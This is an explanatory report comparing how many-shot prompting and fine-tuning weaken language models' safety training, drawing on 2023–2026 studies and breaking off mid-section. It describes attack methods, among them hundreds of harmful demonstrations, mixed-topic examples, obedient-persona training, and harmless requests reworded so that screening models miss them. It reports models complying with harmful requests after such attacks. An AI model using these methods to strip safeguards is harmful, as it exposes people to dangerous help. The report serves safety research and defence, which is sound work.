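# The safety of in-context learning and fine-tuning in long-context language models

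## What are in-context learning and fine-tuning, and why compare their risks?

In-context learning and fine-tuning both use examples to change the behavior of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt, the text that a user or an application sends to the model, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning trains the model on the examples, which changes it. Businesses use both methods for routine tasks, such as getting answers in a house style or sorting complaints by topic. Both also work with harmful examples, and researchers have used each to get answers that a model's developer had trained it to refuse.

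### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which normally don't change afterward, and the model uses the same weights for every user.

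The context window is the most text a model can read at once, counted in tokens. Instructions, documents and the conversation so far must all fit inside it. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) put the largest windows of April 2024 at 1,000,000 tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

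A demonstration is one example in a prompt, usually a question with its answer. It is also called a shot, hence "few-shot" and "many-shot". Demonstrations are the best-studied source of in-context learning, though other text in a prompt can have the same effect. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) also counts learning from explanations, worked reasoning and feedback during a conversation as in-context learning, as long as the weights do not change.

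### One hundred examples, two routes

Suppose a shop has collected 100 customer questions, each with an answer in the shop's preferred style of two sentences and no greeting. At 150 tokens a pair, the set comes to 15,000 tokens.

The shop can paste all 100 pairs into a prompt and put a new customer's question at the end. The model then computes

P_θ(answer | 100 pairs, new question),

the probability of each possible answer given everything that stands before it, where θ stands for the weights. Nothing happens to θ. The difference lies in the activations, the temporary values that the model computes as it reads, because the values at each token depend on the tokens before it. After a hundred two-sentence answers, another two-sentence answer becomes very probable. Take the pairs out and the effect is gone. A request that arrives without them, from the shop or from anybody else, meets the same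 model as before.

This also means that the shop must resend the pairs with every question. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for the model, one of the company's strongest, or $1 if the system still holds the text from an earlier request. The 100 pairs would cost 15 cents per question at the first rate and 1.5 cents at the second.

Alternatively, the shop can upload the pairs as a training file. For each pair, the training program feeds in the question and checks how probable the model finds the shop's answer. The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood,

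−log P_θ(answer | question),

which is zero when the model is certain of that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The program works out, for each weight it may change, which direction would lower this number, and moves the weight a small step that way. It goes through the file once or several times; each full pass is an epoch. At the end θ has become a slightly different set of weights, θ′, and the model computes

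P_θ′(answer | new question).

The formula no longer includes the demonstrations. Training on them has changed the weights, so the shop can send a question alone and still get a two-sentence answer with no greeting. This procedure is called supervised fine-tuning, "supervised" because the training data include the right answers.

Fine-tuning produces a second model alongside the original. Google describes the tuned model as the original combined with the newly learned parameters, and according to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the tuned model gets its own ID. The change lasts through every conversation until someone deletes the tuned model or the provider retires the original model. It affects everyone whose requests go to that ID, which for a shop's help desk means all of the shop's customers, but it doesn't affect the provider's other customers.

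In-context learning can affect all of an application's users, as fine-tuning does, if the application attaches the same 100 pairs to every request. But the shop can undo this by editing the prompt, and anyone who inspects it can see which examples are influencing the answers. Inspecting the fine-tuned weights θ′ reveals very little, because they contain no readable list of the examples used to train them.

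A hundred examples is realistic for either in-context learning or fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide sets a minimum of 10 for fine-tuning and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises at least 100 to 500. In a prompt, the shop's 100 pairs would fill 1.5% of a million-token window, which has room for more than 6,000.

### Other forms of fine-tuning, and how models learn to refuse

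Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write a good answer to every question. Preference optimisation trains on judgements about which of two answers is better, which are often easier to provide. Each training item has a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, according to Google's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method.

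In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model writes its own answers during training. A scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scorer is often a second model, called a preference model, that has learned from people's judgements.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lowers the cost of fine-tuning and can be combined with any of these methods. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights, and full fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA freezes each table it is applied to and learns a correction, formed by multiplying two much thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million numbers, a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Google's tuning service lets customers choose the size of such a correction, which it calls an adapter. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and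 time.

Developers also use fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests. After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model will continue almost any kind of text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions. If they stop there, they have a helpful-only model, which answers dangerous questions much as it answers any others. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used such a model to write the harmful demonstrations for their experiments. To make the model refuse, developers add safety training, which typically includes supervised examples of refusals to harmful requests and reinforcement learning that gives harmful answers lower scores.

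Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so later fine-tuning can reverse its changes to the model's weights. Anwar and colleagues point to evidence that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a model's abilities without removing them, so a test may miss an ability the model still has. Safety training gives harmful answers a low but nonzero prior, meaning their probability before the model has read any demonstrations. Harmful demonstrations can raise the probability of harmful answers within a single prompt, while harmful training data can raise it permanently.

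Researchers usually measure this risk by the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate. Negative log-likelihood is a finer measure because it can show a harmful answer becoming more likely while the model still refuses every time.

### Where the comparison came from

In April 2024 Anil and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described many-shot jailbreaking, which overrides a model's safety training with a prompt containing dozens or hundreds of harmful demonstrations. In the report's impact statement, Deep Ganguli compared long prompts with fine-tuning. Ganguli observed that developers may have strong economic reasons to let customers fine-tune models, and that fine-tuning can override safety training, as Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023. The new results suggested to Ganguli that "even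 simpler and cheaper in-context learning is sufficient to override safety training". Ganguli asked developers to think harder about the safety of offering both long context windows and fine-tuning.

The statement gives no prices or side-by-side test to support "simpler and cheaper", though the claim is plausible because writing a prompt takes no training run. Which method is cheaper depends on how many harmful answers someone wants. A prompt costs little to use once but must be sent with every request, whereas a training run costs more at the start and then needs no demonstrations. The basic form of the prompt-based attack also required direct access to a model through its programming interface (API), because the ordinary chat applications of the time did not let users insert an invented dialogue history.

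In the statement, Ganguli also warned developers against assuming that a longer context window is a harmless improvement, calling it a seemingly innocuous update that opened a line of attack nobody had examined before release. Ganguli said the problem might never have a complete fix.

A research agenda by Anwar and colleagues, also from 2024, lists 18 unsolved problems that stand in the way of assurance, by which they mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. In-context learning is the first. Engineers can vouch for a bridge or an aircraft because they understand the physics. Language models lack a corresponding theory, and in-context learning makes this a bigger problem because it lets behaviour change after testing has ended. A developer can test fixed weights on many thousands of prompts, but if nobody knows which texts produce which changes, those tests are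 weak evidence of what the same weights will do after half a million tokens that no tester saw. Anwar and colleagues warn that in-context learning might bypass safeguards in this way, or give a model dangerous abilities that it did not show before.

Many of the unknowns the agenda identifies are basic. Researchers disagreed on whether in-context learning is a sophisticated kind of pattern-matching or a learning procedure that runs inside the model. Their ideas about which features of the pretraining text give rise to it came mostly from toy settings much simpler than real language. They also didn't know what a prompt can and cannot make a model do. If some prompt exists for every behaviour, preventing jailbreaks altogether may be impossible. A 2024 proof by Petrov and colleagues, which the agenda discusses, offers some support for this possibility by showing that a fairly small model can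 imitate any continuous function, to any accuracy, given the right prompt. But the proof relies on weights set by hand and unrealistically long prompts, so its bearing on real models is unclear.

The agenda's most practical question is how training choices strengthen or weaken in-context learning. It cites a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that prompts more readily override what larger models had learned before, and that training a model to follow instructions reduces this tendency. Anwar and colleagues hoped that understanding such effects better would help developers control the strength of in-context learning. They also left open the question of what in-context learning has in common with older forms of machine learning. Fine-tuning has its own entry among the agenda's 18 problems, partly because its effects spread to new situations in ways that are hard to predict.

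### What developers offer in 2026

Context windows of a million tokens are now common. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one for all four current Claude models, including the small, cheap Haiku 5.5. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's *Featured Gemini models* lists a million tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and AI Toolbox, a third-party site, reports 1,048,576 for the newer Gemini 4 models.

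Fine-tuning is less widely available. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which featured in much of the research on harmful fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's published timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions, shut down eight days later. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning, and Anthropic's overview lists no fine-tuning option for its current models.

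Google still sells both supervised and preference tuning for Gemini, and its worked example uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also tunes open models. Google's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers this for the Gemma 4 family. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through its cloud, including with DPO. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can fine-tune it on their own machines without asking a provider.

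Outsiders' access to in-context learning and fine-tuning has changed since Ganguli wrote. They can send very long prompts to several of the strongest closed models but cannot train the weights. With open-weight models, anyone with the hardware can do both.

### What would count as safe

A good defence keeps harmful behaviour rare however many bad examples the model meets, while still letting the model learn from good ones. The first requirement follows from how Anil and colleagues judged defences against long prompts. They wanted additional harmful demonstrations to have no effect, however long the prompt. A defence that only raises the number of demonstrations an attacker needs may fail when the context window gets longer. For fine-tuning, the equivalent is a model that keeps refusing harmful requests whatever the training file contains and however often the training repeats it.

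The second half rules out some easy answers. A developer could block the harmful examples by shrinking the context window to 4,000 tokens or closing fine-tuning to everyone. These measures would also block the shop's 100 pairs, because their 15,000 tokens would no longer fit in the prompt and the shop could not train on them. Anil and colleagues rejected short windows for this reason. A model that ignored all its demonstrations would fail in the same way, since it would refuse every harmful request but would not pick up the shop's house style.

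Some safeguards work outside the model. OpenAI, for example, tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. These tests can protect the public from a harmful model, but they don't make the original model harder to corrupt, and they don't cover models that people fine-tune on their own hardware.

It is uncertain whether any model can pass both tests at once. The shop's examples have the same form as an attacker's, a question followed by the kind of answer the writer wants. Anil and colleagues suspected that a model may use the same internal mechanisms to learn from both. If so, weakening its response to the attacker's examples could also weaken its response to the shop's.

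## What do many harmful examples in a long prompt do to a model?

Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that five harmful demonstrations had no effect on Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2.0, but that 256 consistently overrode its safety training. Other researchers have since found that in some models the effect levels off as examples are added, and some argue that much of the effect comes from the length of the prompt itself.

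### The 2024 experiments

In each trial, a model received a prompt full of harmful demonstrations in random order, followed by a new request. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations and ran three kinds of test. The first used requests for help with serious misuse: violent or hateful material, deception, discrimination, and regulated content such as drugs and gambling. The second used yes-or-no questions that test for traits like psychopathy, where the harmful answer is the one a malevolent person would give. The third used harmless questions, with demonstrations in which the assistant insulted the user.

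On the personality questions and the insult test, the models adopted the demonstrated behaviour almost completely. On the misuse requests, the rate of harmful responses was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. With 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 answered 61% of the requests in the deception category.

Anil and colleagues tested prompts with up to 256 demonstrations. The longest prompts were about 70,000 tokens, or about 270 tokens per demonstration. A prompt that long would fill only 7% of a million-token context window, a size that is now common. The full window has room for more than 3,600 demonstrations of the same length.

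To see whether the problem was specific to Claude, the researchers tested the personality questions on Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers. Llama 2's context window held only 4,096 tokens, so the effect doesn't require a very long prompt if the demonstrations are short. The researchers left out Google's models because Google did not give outsiders the necessary token probabilities.

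Part of the team also repeated the work separately, with its own code, on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. Claude 2.0 was one of the most robust models tested, but many-shot jailbreaking succeeded against it more often than any other technique in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Examples on one topic, requests on another

Someone who wants dangerous information usually can't supply a hundred examples of it, so Anil and colleagues tested whether demonstrations on some topics would unlock answers on others. They took their final requests from the deception category and varied the topics of the demonstrations. The attack failed when all the demonstrations were about discrimination, but when the demonstrations came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations of deception. Most of the other categories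 followed the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that a hundred answers about discrimination fit a narrow rule, such as answering that one kind of request, while a varied set is hard to fit with any rule narrower than answering everything. The researchers speculated that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might get a model to answer any request. If so, withholding dangerous examples from attackers would give little protection, because they could use harmful examples that are easier to find.

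### The power law

Besides the harmful-response rate, the researchers tracked the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which fell along a regular curve:

E[−log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer after n demonstrations, averaged over many requests, where E is the average and log is the natural logarithm. On the right, C is the intercept, which sets where the curve starts and equals the value after one demonstration if K is zero. A model with a low prior for harmful answers has a high C. The exponent α sets how fast the value falls with further demonstrations. K is the floor that the value approaches as n grows.

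When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log C − α log n on the right, which is a straight line with slope −α on a chart with logarithmic scales. The results for all five models followed such a line once the prompt held enough demonstrations.

Suppose K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 10. The value after 100 demonstrations is then 10/√100 = 1. The table compares this case with a model whose intercept is twice as high and one that has a floor of 2. The numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

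| Demonstrations | C = 10, K = 0 | C = 20, K = 0 | C = 10, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 256 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If C doubles, an attacker needs 400 demonstrations instead of 100 to reach a value of 1. More generally, when K is zero, reaching a value v takes (C/v)^(1/α) demonstrations. At 150 tokens each, going from 100 to 400 demonstrations lengthens the prompt from 15,000 tokens to 60,000. That would have been a solid defence when context windows held 4,000 tokens, but it is weak now.

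Changing the exponent has a much larger effect. If C stays at 10 and α drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the attacker needs 10,000 demonstrations, or 1.5 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold. If α rises to 1 instead, 10 demonstrations are enough. This is why the researchers paid so much attention to the exponent and were worried to find that ordinary safety training raised the intercept without reducing the exponent.

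The results on model size were also worrying. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. They suggested that this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning in general, at least on some tasks.

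Other changes to the prompt mainly affected where the curve started. Changing the speaker labels in the invented dialogue shifted the intercept but left the slope much the same. A filter that looks for one layout may therefore only make an attacker switch to another. Combining the demonstrations with a different kind of jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every length tested, though a second combination gave mixed results.

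The values in the table do not translate directly into harmful-response rates. For a yes-or-no question, a value of 1 corresponds to a probability of e^(−1), or about 37%. For a long answer, the value depends on the probability of one particular wording, and a model could comply every time while giving that wording a tiny probability. The curve shows how quickly demonstrations shift a model's probabilities, but measuring how often it gives harmful answers requires sampling its answers and counting the harmful ones.

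### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues suspected that models use the same mechanisms to learn from harmful and harmless examples. If so, correct answers to harmless questions should become more likely in the same way as harmful answers did. They tested this by measuring in-context learning on six benchmarks unrelated to harm, including trivia, logic problems and common-sense questions, and found that the results also followed power laws.

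This supports the idea but doesn't prove it. Many unrelated processes produce power laws, so two curves of the same form can have different causes. The researchers also showed that two simple copying mechanisms produce similar curves in a simplified mathematical model, but they did not test whether real language models use either one. The finding on model size is perhaps better evidence, since the models that learned faster from examples in general were also easier to jailbreak with them.

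Developers can also use the harmless benchmarks to check whether a defence has flattened the curve for harmful behaviour without flattening the one for useful tasks.

### Models that level off

The power law with K = 0 implies that a long enough prompt will always succeed. In *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found models for which this did not seem to be true. Harmful demonstrations worked against two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, but failed against models from Meta's Llama family. The demonstrations made harmful answers more likely in the Llama models, but the probability reached a plateau, and the researchers judged these models safe even with very many examples.

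A plateau corresponds to a positive K in the formula. With K = 2, as in the last column of the table, going from 100 demonstrations to 400 lowers the value only from 3 to 2.5, and no number of demonstrations can bring it to 2. For a one-word answer, that would cap the probability at about 14%. With K = 5, the cap would be below 1%. So the result fits the formula that Anil and colleagues used, and conflicts only with the assumption that K is near zero. They said that either raising K or lowering the exponent would make an effective defence.

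It is less clear why one group found Llama models vulnerable and the other found them safe. The 2024 comparison across five models used only the personality questions, where the harmful answer can be a single word. A model might learn to say yes to an unpleasant question about itself and still refuse to write dangerous instructions. If so, both findings could be correct, and "about 128 demonstrations" would be a poor estimate of how many it takes to get seriously harmful help from a Llama model.

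### Is the length of the prompt to blame?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) raised a bigger challenge in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and compared how much each kind weakened the safety of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Each prompt ended with one of 50 clearly harmful questions, and they ran every experiment five times with the examples reshuffled.

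Harmful demonstrations were not especially effective at producing harmful responses. In the Llama models, harmless questions with harmless answers led to more harmful responses than harmful demonstrations did, at every length. Meaningless placeholder text and a single harmful example repeated many times each worked about as well as harmful demonstrations, or better. The topic of the demonstrations made little difference, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found.

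Kim and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations separately from the length, using sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful demonstrations, with each set filling 128,000 tokens. They found that the harmful-response rate depended mainly on prompt length and rose sharply near the maximum length. By contrast, under the power law in the worked example, sixteen times as many demonstrations should cut the negative log-likelihood to a quarter and make harmful responses much more common.

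Length alone may not explain so much, because the main experiments opened every prompt with an instruction hostile to safety. When the researchers used a plain, safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, though their resistance weakened somewhat at the greatest lengths. The experiments therefore mostly show that long filler can help a hostile instruction succeed, and are much weaker evidence that filler can make a model misbehave without one.

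The other reason is that, as Kim and colleagues note, Meta had reported improving Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot jailbreaking through fine-tuning. Before instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model behaved as the 2024 results would predict, giving more harmful responses after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones, but the finished model showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps Meta's training made the model more resistant to long runs of harmful dialogue but not to long runs of other text. If so, the surprising strength of filler would partly be a side effect of that training.

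### Separating examples from length

The standard many-shot experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of prompt length, because every added demonstration also makes the prompt longer. Separating them requires holding one constant while changing the other.

Researchers can test the effect of content by filling a fixed number of tokens with harmful demonstrations, harmless demonstrations or meaningless text. Harmful demonstrations should do the most damage if the model is learning from the examples, while all three should do about equal damage if it is failing because of length. Researchers can test the effect of length by keeping the demonstrations constant and adding filler. Both tests need a neutral instruction, as well as harmless tasks at each length to show whether the model can still do anything useful.

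Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, came close to the first test. They fixed the total number of demonstrations, using totals from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. Harmful responses generally became more common as that share rose in three of four open-weight models, while the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, stayed resistant throughout. Length can't explain the increase, because the number of demonstrations didn't change.

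One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B, for which Kim and colleagues had reported the opposite, that harmless examples did more damage. The hostile instruction in the 2025 experiments is the most likely explanation for the difference, though the two groups also used different demonstrations and prompt layouts. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so even their longest prompts held no more than about 64,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. They therefore did not test prompts closer to 128,000 tokens, where Kim and colleagues saw the sharpest rise.

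The original experiments also contain evidence that models learn from the content of the demonstrations. Filler might stop a model from refusing, but it is hard to see how it could make a model insult people who ask harmless questions, so that behaviour must come from the demonstrations. In the topic experiment, demonstrations about discrimination failed where a varied set succeeded, which also suggests that content matters. Llama 2 adopted the harmful personality answers within a window of 4,096 tokens, so extreme length is unlikely to explain the failure.

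At least many models, therefore, do learn from harmful examples in the prompt. The prompt's length may well add a separate weakness, but the evidence for this is strongest when something else in the prompt is already pushing the model towards harm.

### Long documents without an attack

A long prompt can also affect safety when it contains no demonstrations. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,543 cases, each with an instruction and a long document, averaging 5,424 words. Paid workers searched the internet for documents on sensitive subjects and wrote instructions likely to draw an unsafe response. The tasks included answering questions, summarising, rewriting and role-playing. The benchmark leaves out many-shot jailbreaking.

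Fourteen of the 16 models gave safe responses in fewer than 55% of cases. The exceptions were two Claude 3.5 models, Haiku at 77.7% and Sonnet at 76.8%. GPT-4o scored 40.4%, and Mistral 7B came last at 12.3%. Every model scored higher when given the same instructions without the documents.

The scoring accounts for part of the drop. With a document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, the model needed only one safe answer. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, a model that was safe 74% of the time on one answer would be safe on both only 55% of the time. The table shows this calculation for four of the models.

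| Model | Safe without the document | Expected from stricter scoring alone | Safe with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% |

Real pairs of answers are probably not independent, because a model that handles a request safely once is likely to do so again. The third column therefore probably overestimates how much of the drop the scoring could explain. Even so, the scoring might explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and all of it for Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate is far too small to explain the drop.

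Lu and colleagues also looked at content and length separately, using two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models. In 400 cases, they replaced the document with random words or with an unrelated document of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original, relevant document, but for the Llama models the differences between the three kinds of text were fairly small.

In another test, they shortened the documents while keeping the most relevant passages. The GPT-4o models became much less safe within the first 500 words and then hardly changed, while the Llama models kept getting worse as the text grew to more than 8,000 words. So the presence of a relevant document seems to be the main problem for the GPT-4o models, and length seems to matter more for the Llama models. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues, who worked mostly with Llama and Qwen models, saw length as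 the main cause.

### Measurements on newer models

Harmful demonstrations continued to work on much stronger models than Claude 2.0. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice after many-shot prompts, in a test taken from the 2024 research. The earlier models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 scored almost exactly the same. Anthropic called the weakness concerning but said that its protections against the gravest dangers did not depend only on the model's behaviour.

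Several studies have tested newer models with long prompts that contain no harmful demonstrations. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful and harmless tasks to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and more in one case. Refusal rates rose in some cases and fell in others. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of random text. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. Its rate fell with padding, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to half the original rate according to its results. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not decrease.

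A lower refusal rate did not necessarily make an agent more dangerous. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training might be causing some of the extra refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 was more worrying because, with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed somewhat more of the harmful work. An evaluation that counted only refusals would have ranked these agents quite differently from one that also checked what they completed.

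Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring figures in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* As a control for a different experiment, they placed 100 openly harmful requests in longer and longer texts and tested 15 models. Without any added text, all the models responded safely every time. The average rate of safe responses fell only to 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%, but no other model finished below 91%.

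The scoring in this study was lenient, since a response counted as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the top mark for fulfilling the harmful request. The requests were also easy to recognise, because they came from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023 that developers have had years to prepare for. These differences seem to matter a lot, since GPT-4o mini was safe 97% of the time at 64,000 tokens in the test by Fu and colleagues, but only 37% of the time on the much shorter documents of LongSafety. The high scores of 2026 therefore don't show that newer models have solved the problem that LongSafety measured. They do suggest that length alone rarely makes a recent model carry out an explicit harmful request, at least up to 64,000 tokens.

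## How does fine-tuning weaken safety training, and what limits the damage?

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of its refusals. Training on harmless examples also weakened refusals.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 themselves. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

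| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training Llama 2 on ten harmful examples took only five weight updates. The persona examples contained nothing harmful, but they taught the model to present itself as an assistant that always obeys, and the test requests then addressed it as that assistant. Before training, the same persona instructions had not made either model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the highest rate that Qi and colleagues reached across several lengths of training.

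Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, the kind of data an honest customer might use. Fine-tuning on them damaged safety training less than the harmful examples did, but a business using them would not expect any damage. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, generally increased the damage to Llama 2.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

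Every training example pushes a model away from the answer it would have given and towards the answer in the training data. A harmful example pushes it from refusing to complying. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Safety Offset Learning* that a harmless example can push in the same direction. Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. If the training data answers such a request normally and helpfully, the model learns not to refuse, and may then refuse fewer harmful requests too.

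The October 2026 paper gives two conditions for fine-tuning to make a model less inclined to refuse in general. The model must refuse many of the training requests at first, so that it has a lot of refusing to unlearn. The training requests must also offer no shortcut, meaning a superficial feature that lets the model fit the answers without becoming less inclined to refuse other requests.

To test the conditions separately, Wang and colleagues inserted alarming words into harmless requests and kept the original answers. With four such words scattered through each request, Llama 3.1 8B at first refused 91% of them. After training, it failed to refuse 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With the same four words at the end of each request, it at first refused 94%, but after training it failed to refuse only 5% of the AdvBench requests, presumably because it had learned to ignore the end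 of a request. A single scattered word left no such shortcut, but the model refused few of those requests before training, and afterward it failed to refuse 11% of the AdvBench requests. Each combination had only one training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 69% and 5% is large. The result resembles the topic experiment in many-shot jailbreaking, where demonstrations on one narrow subject also failed to carry over.

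For their main test, the researchers reworded about 1,000 everyday requests to make refusal more likely and again kept the harmless answers. Llama Guard, a screening model, flagged none of the examples. The table shows average harm scores on AdvBench after training, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help.

| Model | Ordinary examples | Reworded examples | Openly harmful examples |
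|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Two other sets of harmful requests gave similar results. The reworded examples significantly weakened the safety training of all three models, though much less than openly harmful examples did. Counting refusals alone would have exaggerated the damage. In one experiment, a model trained only on reworded examples failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, but its average harm score was 2.47, so many of the answers can't have been much use to an attacker.

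Safety offset learning probably doesn't explain all the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues saw. Llama 3.1 8B refuses only about 3% of ordinary Alpaca requests, so ordinary data gives it few refusals to unlearn. Yet in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training the model on 100 Alpaca examples raised its harmful-response rate from 6% to 75%. The rate still reached 53% when they chose the 100 examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety.

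Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mostly affects the last steps of a model's computation, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs those steps but leaves the recognition intact. When they copied the final layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one, they restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This is limited support for their explanation, because the final layer almost entirely determines the next token, so swapping it should restore refusals whatever the cause of the damage. Stronger evidence is that starting the answer with an apology cut one damaged model's rate of harmful answers from 60% to 2%. The apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had most of what it needed to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites related findings that safety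 training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a small part of the weights.

The jump to 75% came from full fine-tuning with five passes through the data. That training also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, the same number of Alpaca examples left the harmful-response rate at 2%. Wang and colleagues also used LoRA to train on 100 ordinary examples as a control, and they too found no loss of safety. The method of training on harmless data can evidently matter as much as the data's content.

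### Does ordinary task data do harm by accident?

Many customers fine-tune for tasks with right answers, such as arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, using data that look unlike Alpaca. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) judged that these customers were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven task datasets in the usual format. None of these models gave a harmful answer on one set of test requests, and on a second set they all gave harmful answers less often than the original model, which did so for 19% of requests. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on one of the datasets, gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests.

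However, Eiras and colleagues deliberately raised Llama 2's harmful-response rate by at least 25 percentage points on six of the seven datasets by changing only how the tasks were presented. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.6% of the altered examples.

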